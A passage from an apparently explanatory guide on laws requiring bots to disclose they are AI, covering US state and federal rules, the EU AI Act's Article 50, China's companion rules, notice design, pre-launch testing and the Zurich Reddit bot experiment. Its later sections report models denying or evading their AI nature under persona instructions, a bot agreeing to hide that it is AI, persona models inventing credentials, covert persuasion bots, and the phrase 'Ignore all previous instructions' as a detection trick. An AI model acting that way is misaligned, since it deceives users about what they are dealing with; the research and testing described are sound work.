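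That calculation probably doesn't describe the law as enacted. A fiscal note of 4 May, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB 26-1263* (2026), still included the $5,000 penalty, but neither the final fiscal note nor the official summary mentions it. *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), a press release from Healthier Colorado, which campaigned for the bill, gives the penalty as $20,000 per violation under the state's Consumer Protection Act, with no cap on the total. The same evening could then cost up to $800,000 if a court counted every output separately, or up to $20,000 if it counted the evening as one violation.

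### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress has considered disclosure bills since at least 2018 but has not enacted a general duty to disclose. That year Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill that would have required social media companies to disclose all bots on their platforms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri, Who Are You* (2018), it would also have banned political campaigns from using social media bots for advertising. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. It would also ban AI companions for minors.

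A federal law could also remove state duties, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked officials to draft a bill overriding many such laws, but not those that protect children. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so operators must still follow state rules until Congress or a court displaces them. The companion laws are probably more likely to survive than general disclosure rules because they focus on minors.

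Federal officials have also criticised individual states. Colorado replaced its general AI act after criticism from industry, but the Federal Trade Commission was still not satisfied, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The act deals with automated decisions about people and is separate from the state's chatbot law.

### The free-speech objection

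The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. A duty to write "I am a bot" is forced speech, so a court could strike it down if the state's reasons were too weak or the duty too broad.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made this objection to AB 410 in a letter discussed in the Assembly committee's analysis. It accepted that a rule might target malicious or deceptive bots, but argued that a rule for all bots serves no significant interest. A bot that gives pre-written answers delivers the speech of the people who wrote them, and humans also write the code of more sophisticated bots. *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), by the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, raises two further problems. Some artistic bots depend on the audience being unsure what they are. And when someone accuses an anonymous account of being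 an undisclosed bot, its human owner may have to give up their anonymity to prove otherwise. Such accusations are likely to be common because people often mistake humans for AI.

The committee replied that AB 410 did not restrict what a bot could talk about, and that courts review disclosure rules less strictly than bans on speech. It quoted a 2018 appeals court ruling, *Citizens United v. Schneiderman*, that courts "routinely" uphold such rules. That precedent is weak because the case concerned charities that had to give New York regulators their donors' names, and in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a similar California requirement in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*. An older decision, *Zauderer* (1985), gives better support. It allows states to require plain factual statements in advertising to prevent deception, and "this is a bot" fits that description. *Zauderer* would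 help defend a rule for Emma, but it would help much less with a rule about political bots, because the Court has protected anonymous campaigning, most clearly in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).

The committee also argued that a modern chatbot's output may not be anyone's speech. It relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett suggested that an algorithm has constitutional protection when it carries out a human's expressive choice, but that it is less clear any human has made such a choice when a company lets a large language model decide what to remove. The committee reasoned that the programmers of a generative chatbot likewise don't choose its words.

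Barrett was writing only for herself, though, and raised the question without settling it. The argument is also incomplete, because even if nobody is the author of a chatbot's messages, AB 410 put the duty to disclose on the person using the bot, who has First Amendment rights. The committee conceded that its bill might interfere with free speech where someone had closely shaped a bot to deliver their own message.

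On this reasoning, the political bot has the strongest claim to protection, since its operator chooses the message and the subject is an election, while the companion bot that generates its own conversation has the weakest. SB 1001's conditions about intent and deception make the law hard to apply but easier to defend in court, because a state has good reason to stop people from knowingly deceiving buyers and voters. AB 410 would have been easier to apply but also easier to challenge in court.

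## Meeting the European Union's duty to disclose, with China's rules compared

The European Union's main rule on bots applies even if nobody means to deceive and the bot is not selling anything or seeking votes. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A business that uses the system in its work is a deployer, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers.

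The most detailed reading of the article is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission wrote them for the regulators who enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but in a cover note, the European Commission (2026) put off formal adoption until every language version was ready. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now lists them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The page gives no adoption date, but the Commission last updated it on 5 November, which fits reports of formal adoption that month. Adoption was waiting only for translations, so the July wording should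 still hold, but the version on that page is the safer one to cite.

### Five decisions

A provider can work through the duty in this order:

1. **Is it an AI system?** Traditional out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies are not.
2. **Is it intended to interact?** It must be capable of a two-way exchange. One prompt and one reply are enough, and the system may write first. A spam filter doesn't qualify.
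3. **Is the interaction direct?** It isn't if a human stands between the AI and the other person.
4. **Is it with natural persons, meaning individual humans?** Employees and professionals count. Exchanges between software systems don't, if no person is meant to see the output.
5. **Does an exception apply?** One covers interactions that are obviously with an AI, and the other covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime.

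If the first four answers are yes and the fifth is no, the provider must make sure that people are told.

The first question makes the EU rule narrower in one respect than California's SB 1001, which covers automated accounts of any kind. A rule-based chatbot such as ELIZA would probably need no notice in the EU. The second question probably excludes the accounts in Adler and colleagues' example that only repost what people have written, because those accounts don't converse with anyone. But the guidelines cover AI bots on social networks that can interact directly with people.

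The crime exception lets police use an undercover AI agent without a notice, as long as the law authorises it and provides safeguards for other people's rights. It does not cover a chatbot through which the public can report crimes. The Act also exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. The European Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, since a notice would ruin the experiment.

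An open-source licence does not exempt a provider from Article 50. The duty covers any provider that puts its system on the EU market, even if the provider is based elsewhere. It can also cover a provider whose system's output is used in the EU, although incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use there should not be enough by itself.

### Replies that a human has reviewed

Customer service staff often use AI to draft replies. If an employee properly reviews a draft and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee, and Article 50(1) doesn't require a notice. It isn't enough that a human could have stepped in. If a service sends both reviewed and unreviewed replies, the duty covers only the AI-generated replies that nobody has properly reviewed. SB 1001's test instead applies to the account as a whole.

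The guidelines don't define a proper review of a chat message. They are more specific about published articles, where human review can remove a separate duty to label AI-written text, but "a mere superficial, grammatical check" does not count. A regulator would probably apply a similar standard to chat, and an employee who approves a new draft every few seconds would not meet it. An outsider would find it hard to prove that a reply wasn't properly reviewed, since reviewed and unreviewed replies can look identical to the customer.

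### When it is obvious that the other party is an AI

The Act measures obviousness by what a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would realise in the circumstances. This resembles the reasonable-person tests in Maine and California, but the Commission leaves much less room for argument. A provider must be able to show that the exception applies, and there must be "almost no doubt left" about what the person is dealing with.

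The provider works out who is likely to use the system, including people it wasn't designed for, and then whether an average member of that audience would realise they are dealing with AI. Most people know chatbots exist but may still fail to recognise one, so general awareness isn't enough. A human profile picture, a natural-sounding voice or personalised replies make the AI less obvious. The Commission says that a provider cannot rely on the exception if the general public can use the system and the audience therefore includes children or other vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious.

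That is arguably stricter than the Act, which refers to a well-informed and observant person. Nearly everyone who opens a well-known chatbot app knows it is AI, so a provider could reasonably argue that no notice is necessary. Few providers are likely to go to court over this, because a one-line notice is very easy to add. The strict reading also fits the evidence on short text chats, in which people often mistake the machine for a human.

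The guidelines give examples of systems that still qualify. One is an AI that is built into a home appliance and only helps to operate it. Another is computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, provided it is clear to every user that nobody else can take part. A robotic pet that closely imitates a real animal does not qualify.

### A business that buys its chatbot

The duty falls on the provider because Article 50(1) is a rule about design: the system has to reach its users with a way of informing them already built in. One vendor may supply thousands of shops, so this also saves each shop from having to solve the same problem. Suppose the shoe shop with the chat assistant called Emma is in Lyon. Its position depends on how it got her:

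- If the shop subscribes to a ready-made chatbot and adds it to its website unchanged, the vendor is the provider and has the duty. The shop is only a deployer.
- If the shop pays a contractor to build Emma and launches her under the shop's name, the shop is the provider, because it had the system developed. The company whose language model Emma runs on is not responsible for her notice, since Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models.
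- If the shop retrains a ready-made chatbot on its own data and relaunches it under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system. The original vendor stays responsible for the original one.

The guidelines don't cover a shop that changes only the chatbot's name. The shop has not developed anything, so it probably remains a deployer, but it would be safer to act as if it had the duty to disclose.

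Article 50(1) also leaves a gap if the shop hides the vendor's notice, because it doesn't address deployers who do this. The European Commission says that providers must keep people informed for as long as the system is in use, whoever the deployer is. A careful vendor would therefore make the notice difficult to switch off and forbid deployers to remove it. If a deployer removes it anyway, EU consumer law fills part of the gap, because it forbids traders to mislead customers about the main characteristics of what they sell. Those rules apply even when the AI is obvious, but they suit a paid companion app, which sells the AI itself, better than a shop that uses AI to help sell shoes.

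### What the notice has to do

Article 50 doesn't prescribe any wording. People must receive the information clearly, in an accessible form, and no later than their first interaction with the system. In most cases one prominent notice at the start of a session is likely to be enough. The Commission lists several things that are not enough when used alone:

- a statement in the terms and conditions,
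- an invisible watermark or other machine-readable mark,
- a vague word such as "assistant",
- a general notice that "Services on this website use AI", and
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs".

Labelling Emma's window "Assistant" would therefore fail, while "You are chatting with an AI" would pass if customers could easily see it.

Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as companion apps, services that children or elderly people use, financial and health advice, and complaint handling. New York sets an interval of three hours, but the Commission sets none and warns that people can stop noticing reminders if there are too many. A system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused. The Fresno companion, which claims to be a real woman, would break this rule if a user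 asked what it was.

### AI agents that deal with outsiders

An AI agent may deal with people who never chose to use it. According to the European Commission, an agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Its provider often can't know in advance whether the agent will deal with a person or another program. In that case, the agent should identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. It should also remind its own user that it is an AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

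The second disclosure has a weaker legal basis than the first. Article 50(1) only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission bases the further duty to name the person behind the agent on the need for accountability, and a court might decide that the Act doesn't go that far. The second disclosure is still more useful to someone in Shambaugh's position, who needed to know whose agent it was.

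Even a binding version might not have helped him. The duty would have fallen on the provider of the agent software, and users can reconfigure OpenClaw. A person who runs an agent for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no deployer duties under the Act. An agent can also give a false name. The guidelines suggest that agents identify themselves in a verifiable way where feasible, for example with electronic attestations from the EU's digital identity wallets. Those attestations would need to be backed by a technical record of delegation.

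### Three systems put through the sequence

| Decision | Helpdesk bot for customers | Coding assistant for professionals | Agent that emails a restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system? | Yes, unless it only gives fixed, rule-based answers | Yes | Yes |
| Intended to interact? | Yes | Yes | Yes, although it writes first |
| Direct? | Yes, unless staff review and send the replies | Yes | Yes, unless the diner reviews and sends the email |
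| With people? | Yes, customers | Yes, developers | Yes, restaurant staff |
| Exception? | No | Yes, if only professionals can use it | No |
| Result | Notice at the start | No notice | Notice in the email, with the diner's name |

The helpdesk bot is the simplest case, because the guidelines name helpdesk chatbots as systems whose users may think a human is replying. If it handles complaints, it will probably need reminders as well. An internal IT helpdesk can be exempt if the staff who use it are properly trained and know that it is AI.

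A coding assistant for professional developers is exempt because they don't expect a human to be writing the suggestions. If anyone can sign up, including a 14-year-old learning to program, the provider should give a notice. An assistant that proposes changes to strangers' projects and argues with them in the comments has to identify itself to those strangers, because they haven't chosen to use an AI. The guidelines name coding agents among the systems that the duty can cover.

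The restaurant agent could open its email with "I am an AI agent booking a table for Marta Nowak." If another bot runs the restaurant's inbox and no person is meant to read the message, the exchange may fall outside the duty. The agent usually can't tell, so it should include the line every time. If it leaves the line out, the agent's provider is responsible, not Marta.

### Fines and enforcement

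The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a firm with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower, so a chatbot vendor with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. When setting a fine, regulators must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate.

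The same ceilings apply to two related duties. Providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way so that others can detect it as AI-made. Deployers must disclose when content they have generated or altered with AI is a deepfake. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking output, but the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI had no grace period. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the rules on marking and deepfakes. It does not cover Article 50(1), so chatbot providers have to choose and defend their own measures.

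Three kinds of body enforce Article 50:

- National market surveillance authorities handle most cases.
- The Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it, as with a model developer's own chatbot.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's institutions, which face fines of up to €750,000.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, even if it did not affect them. But they need an authority to complain to, and some countries were late in naming one. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that Denmark had still not named one four days after the rules began to apply.

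### China's rules on humanlike AI

China also requires bots to identify themselves, but only when they offer emotional companionship. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) summarizes the rules in English, and *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (シティユーワ法律事務所, 2026) is a law firm's complete Japanese translation.

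The rules, known as the Interim Measures, apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as these don't involve sustained emotional interaction. A customer service bot that also provides regular companionship could therefore come under the rules.

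| | EU, Article 50(1) | China, Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Direct interaction with a person | Sustained emotional interaction with a humanlike AI |
| First notice | By the first interaction | Compulsory, but with no set time |
| Reminders that it is AI | In riskier settings, with no set interval | When a user shows signs of dependence or addiction |
| Reminders about time spent | None | After every two hours of continuous use |
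| Responsible party | The system's provider | The service's provider, with checks by app stores |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The two-hour reminder tells users to watch how long they have been using the service, and doesn't have to repeat that the service is AI. An earlier draft would have required services to tell users they were dealing with AI at login and again every two hours, according to Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*. The final rules require a reminder that the content comes from an AI only when a user seems to be growing dependent. Latham & Watkins link the two-hour reminder to signs of dependence as well, but under the full text it applies to everyone.

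Both systems place the main duty on a provider, but the word covers different parties. In the EU, the provider is the body that developed the system or put its name on it, while in China it is whoever offers the service, which would probably include a company that runs a companion app on a licensed model. China also requires app stores, which have no such role under Article 50, to check that an app has completed its safety assessment and official filings, and to refuse, suspend or remove one that breaks the rules. The EU rule reaches further abroad, since Latham & Watkins think the Chinese measures are unlikely to apply to providers based outside China.

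The EU and Chinese rules have different triggers, as the bots from the American examples show. Emma needs a notice in the EU but not under the Chinese measures. The false nurse, who argues with voters, would also need one in the EU unless campaign staff properly reviewed and sent her replies. In China she would probably fall outside the measures because she doesn't offer emotional support. The Fresno companion would need a notice in both places. China would also forbid the company to offer her to minors as a virtual partner, even if it clearly labelled her.

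The labelling rule is a small part of what China requires of companion services. Providers must also identify minors, collect an emergency contact, step in when a user appears suicidal, and submit a safety assessment before launch. These duties cost far more than a label, and they probably explain why several large companies withdrew products. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the country's biggest AI apps, announced in early July that they would switch off the features that let users build their own characters. Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June. Doubao told its users only that it was adjusting product functions, but Chinese state media confirmed that the shutdowns were made to comply with the new rules. The largest fine under those rules would have been trivial for any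 of the three companies, but regulators can also order a service to close.

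## Writing a disclosure that people notice and the AI keeps to

An operator whose bot needs a notice has to decide how to word it, when to show it and how often to repeat it. The operator also has to keep the bot from contradicting the notice, because a label does little good if Emma, the shoe shop's chat assistant, claims to be human when a customer asks.

### Rewriting a bad notice

The European Commission's list of inadequate notices also works as a checklist. Suppose Emma's chat window shows a photograph of a woman and opens with "Hi, I'm Emma, your personal shopping assistant!" The shop mentions AI in the page footer and in its terms and conditions, and puts an invisible watermark in every reply. The shop has tried to disclose the AI in several ways, but a customer could easily miss all of them.

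| What the shop has | Why it fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Personal shopping assistant" and a woman's photograph | Human shops have assistants too, and the photograph suggests one | Use the word "AI" and an obviously artificial picture |
| "Services on this website use AI" in the footer | Customers can't tell which services | Put the notice in the chat window |
| A clause in the terms and conditions | Hardly anyone reads them | Keep it as a supplement |
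| An invisible watermark | Only software can detect it | Keep it, but add words that people can see |

A better notice would sit just above the box where customers type:

> You are chatting with an AI, not a person. It can help with sizes, prices and orders. To reach our staff, type "staff".

The first sentence is the disclosure. Article 50 doesn't require the other two, but they give customers something to do with the information. The European Commission recommends simple wording close to the input field, especially for children and people with few digital skills. The size of the text also matters. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the labels that Anthropic's Claude and the companion service Character.AI displayed in January 2026. Both were in small type, which the researchers suspect may be a deliberate way to satisfy the rules without spoiling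 the experience.

The notice should appear before the bot's first reply. On the phone, the bot has to say it aloud at the start, because the Commission doesn't accept a distinctive tone on its own. An email can carry a label at the top. The duty applies to each new person, so a bot in a group chat should identify itself again when someone joins. If staff take over from Emma, the label should change, or customers won't know whose answers they are reading.

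### What disclosure does to sales and cooperation

Disclosure can sharply reduce the operator's sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a scripted sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times better than inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%, which would reduce 20 sales per 100 customers to about four. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended calls sooner and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

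*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko et al., 2019) found a similar penalty in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Bots got more cooperation out of people than other people did, but lost that advantage when players knew they were bots. Players stayed biased against the bots even after seeing them cooperate.

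Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and Luo and colleagues found that customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly, so the loss is probably smaller now. It should also be smaller for Emma than for a bot that phones people, because Emma's customers open the chat to get an answer. Disclosing later in the call also reduced the effect, but the customer would then have heard most of the sales pitch thinking the caller was human, and EU law doesn't allow the delay.

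### What it does to persuasion

Labels seem to have much less effect on whether people accept an argument. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed people messages about public policies that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or unlabelled. On average the messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

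Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than the same arguments labelled as human-written. In another, people who learned that AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. A label may even help the persuader. In experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI.

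The sales and persuasion results are compatible if disclosure works mainly by giving people a reason to leave. Luo's customers could hang up, and disclosure shortened their calls. Participants in a persuasion experiment have usually agreed to read the message, and a sound argument is just as sound when a machine makes it. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

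People can also know that they are talking to an AI without knowing its aim. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters, who all knew it was an AI, four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

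| | Hidden aim, eight weeks | Open argument, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation that mentioned it | 212 words |

The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero. Hidden persuasion had few chances to work, since 40% of the people assigned to it never saw basic income mentioned. The open conversation is better evidence about disclosure, because participants knew they were talking to a machine and it still changed their minds. They also rated that chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than one that chatted about autumn. The experiment can't show whether this knowledge made them a little harder to persuade, because no group had the same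 conversation without it.

Disclosure lets people hang up, ask for a human or withhold private information, but it doesn't make a persuasive argument easy to resist. If a bot has an aim that users wouldn't guess, it should disclose that too. "You are chatting with an AI run by the Yes campaign" is more useful to a voter than "You are chatting with an AI".

The operators' motives differ in the same way. A company that makes sales calls has a strong reason to hide its bot, while a campaign that sends written arguments loses little by labelling them, unless the argument depends on who is making it. The false nurse from the American examples needs voters to believe that she works in a hospital, so a label would defeat her purpose. Operators also lose a little by hiding an aim. Velez and colleagues found that people who had used the chatbot with hidden instructions thought it slightly more biased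 and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

### Whether reminders hurt lonely users

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the reminders New York and other states require may be useless or even harmful for people who chose a chatbot for company (University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They say these users already know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Many confide in it because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder meant to weaken the attachment could therefore strengthen it.

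A reminder could also hurt some users who draw comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't a person, because it brings that sadness up again. The researchers' gravest concern is suicide. Campos-Castillo fears that someone who is told a companion does not exist in this reality may want to leave this reality to join it, and points to a young person who, in a final message before dying by suicide, wrote of joining the chatbot.

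Tech Policy Press agrees with the first part of the argument. It cites the "ELIZA effect", named after the 1960s chatbot, in which people attribute feelings to something they know is a program.

The claim that reminders cause harm is still a hypothesis. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo wrote an opinion paper, not a report of a trial, and they call for research into when reminders help and, according to Michigan State University (2026), which wording works best. Reminders are also meant to correct people who have lost track of what they are talking to. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 356 reports from a survey and from Reddit of people who had been unsure whether they were dealing with an AI. Seven concerned AI companions or therapy bots, whose users know at the start that they are talking to an AI but may become less sure over time. Seven reports are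 enough to show that this happens, but too few to show how common it is.

Another reply is that lawmakers can't wait for complete evidence. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science takes this view in *AI Chatbots* (2026), partly because voluntary promises by social media companies did little to prevent harm. This is a reason to regulate these chatbots, but not to require reminders in particular. The commission is more concerned about designs that flatter users, seem human, prolong conversations or make it hard to stop. Changing those designs would probably help a lonely user more than adding another label.

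Gausen and colleagues propose a compromise in which the AI stays in its role until someone asks whether it is human, and then always answers truthfully. This avoids interrupting people who don't want reminders, but the researchers acknowledge that it has the same weakness as Utah's duty to answer.

A companion could reasonably combine a small permanent label with truthful answers, and add reminders where the law requires them or the user seems confused. Operators can at least choose the wording. "I'm not real and I can't care about you" is needlessly cruel. "You're talking with an AI. You've been chatting for three hours, so this may be a good time for a break" gives the same information, although nobody has tested whether it is kinder. Laestadius wants to know when reminders should pause. A fixed interval like New York's doesn't allow pauses, but the EU's approach does.

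### Whether the AI admits to being one

People have many ways of asking whether they're talking to an AI. For *RealityTest*, 784 people in 49 countries wrote or spoke what they would say next in a conversation if they wanted to find out. Only 31% of their 3,152 responses asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), 11% asked for something a machine might not manage, such as a video call, and 3% tried a trick such as "Ignore all previous instructions". The remaining 37% didn't clearly ask anything. People were less direct on dating apps, probably because the question would insult a human match.

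*RealityTest* then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and no instructions about disclosure. The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Models from the same company could differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and GPT-5.1 86%. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model. In text, wording accounted for 26% of the variation and the model for 18%, while in speech the figures were 37% and 10%. A bot that truthfully answers "Are you a bot?" may still fail to disclose when asked "Am I speaking to a human?"

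Developers have released newer models since, so an operator can't rely on these scores. The effect of instructions is probably more lasting. The researchers took the three best models of each kind and changed only what the operator told them:

- With no role, they disclosed 75% to 91% of the time.
- With a role, the range was 52% to 78%.
- With the added instruction "Never say you are AI", it was 3% to 27%.

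Gausen and colleagues had found the same pattern in six older text models. They combined 20 questions with 35 sets of instructions and ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model. Most models disclosed almost every time as a "helpful assistant", but less than half the time as "Jane", aged 20. When the instructions also told them not to say they were AI, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the instructions raised that rate, but it stayed below 25%.

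A similar sentence works much better when nothing contradicts it. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open-weight models a human profession and asked how they had acquired their knowledge. The models revealed that they were AI in nearly every answer when they had no assigned profession, but in only 36% on average when they had one. Some described a medical school and a surgical residency they had never attended. In a second experiment with a neurosurgeon persona, the rate was 23%. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26%, but "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 67%. Diep's questions didn't ask directly whether the model was an AI, so a model that stayed in role wasn't always denying it.

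Written policies are stricter than this behaviour. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act, says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely, even when an operator has given it another name and personality, except in role-play that the user has set up. In *RealityTest*, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed less than 5% of the time when its instructions forbade it to say it was AI. This doesn't prove that it broke the rule, which forbids only denial. The test also counts evasive answers as failures, and these still leave customers not knowing whether they are talking to an AI.

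### A test before launch

An operator can check a bot in a day or two with a shortened version of these experiments:

1. **Test the finished product.** Use the same model, instructions and channel that customers will get. Diep's results show that a model's honesty without a persona is a poor guide to its honesty with one.
2. **Collect 20 direct questions in each language.** *RealityTest* has published 573 written ones in English, French, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin.
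3. **Ask each question at the start of a chat, after 10 exchanges and after 20.** Long conversations made some models more honest and others less, with no clear pattern.
4. **Run every combination ten times.** That makes 600 conversations per language.
5. **Sort the answers into disclosures, evasions and claims to be human.** Only a disclosure passes. Another AI can do the sorting if a person checks a sample.
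6. **Try to talk the bot out of it.** According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Bland AI's bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but agreed to hide this from a patient after hearing that the truth might make her uncomfortable.

A sensible standard is that the AI never claims to be human and never evades the question. If all 600 answers pass, the true failure rate is probably below 0.5%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests, because the 600 trials use only 20 wordings and customers will think of others. Indirect questions need a separate check. When a customer asks "Are you married?", Emma doesn't have to give a full disclosure every time, but she must not claim to have a husband.

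If the bot fails, the operator should first remove any human biography and phrases such as "always stay in character" from its instructions, then add Diep's sentence about answering honestly. If the bot still fails, a separate filter can detect questions about identity and send a fixed reply. The operator should repeat the test whenever the model or the instructions change.

The notice needs its own test with people. After a trial chat, the shop could ask 20 customers "Who answered your questions?" and count how many mention an AI. Unlike the question in Barrington and colleagues' video-call study, this one must not give the answer away. If five of the 20 say they talked to a young woman called Emma, the notice has failed, even if it meets every item on the Commission's list.

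## Finding and penalising bots that do not disclose

Testing a bot before launch helps only operators who want it to disclose that it is a bot. When an operator doesn't want that, somebody else has to find the bot, identify the operator and have legal grounds to act. In the best-known case so far, a forum's moderators learned about the bots only because the people running them told them.

### The experiment on Change My View

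Change My View is a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Its rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-written comments. In March 2025, University of Zurich researchers told the moderators that they had been breaking those rules for several months to test how well AI can change people's minds.

According to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else. The other 13 posted about 1,700 comments. Together they posted only 10 to 15 times a day, about once per account, on a forum with about 7,000 posts a day.

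The bots posed as, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second AI system guessed the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the people they replied to from their posting history, so that the bots could tailor their arguments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* revealed that this system's instructions falsely stated that these users had given informed consent. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in full in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), adds that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again.

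In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, measured by how often people said a reply had changed their view. They also wrote that users "never raised concerns" about AI, according to the news site iAfrica. This is weak evidence that nobody was suspicious, because the forum's rules may have discouraged accusations. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop members from discussing the fake accounts.

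The moderators filed an ethics complaint and told the forum on 26 April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, although it considered the risks minimal. Its ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to follow the platform's rules. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit's chief executive then said the company would explore outside services that "verify humanity", according to Biometric Update's *Proof of personhood protocols jockey to establish networks of ‘verified humans’*.

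Reddit also said that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. That fits the 21 early bans, 62% of the 34 accounts. But Reddit's chief legal officer said the company hadn't known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because a platform can ban suspicious accounts one at a time without discovering that the same people run them.

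A disclosure law might not have helped. California's SB 1001 wouldn't have applied, because the bots weren't selling anything or trying to influence an election. The EU's disclosure duty was not yet in force, and a similar team today could try to claim its exemption for scientific research. The team could also argue that a human had reviewed every comment, as the Zurich researchers said they had. But those researchers checked only for harmful content, which probably falls short of the review that the European Commission expects.

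### How well detectors work

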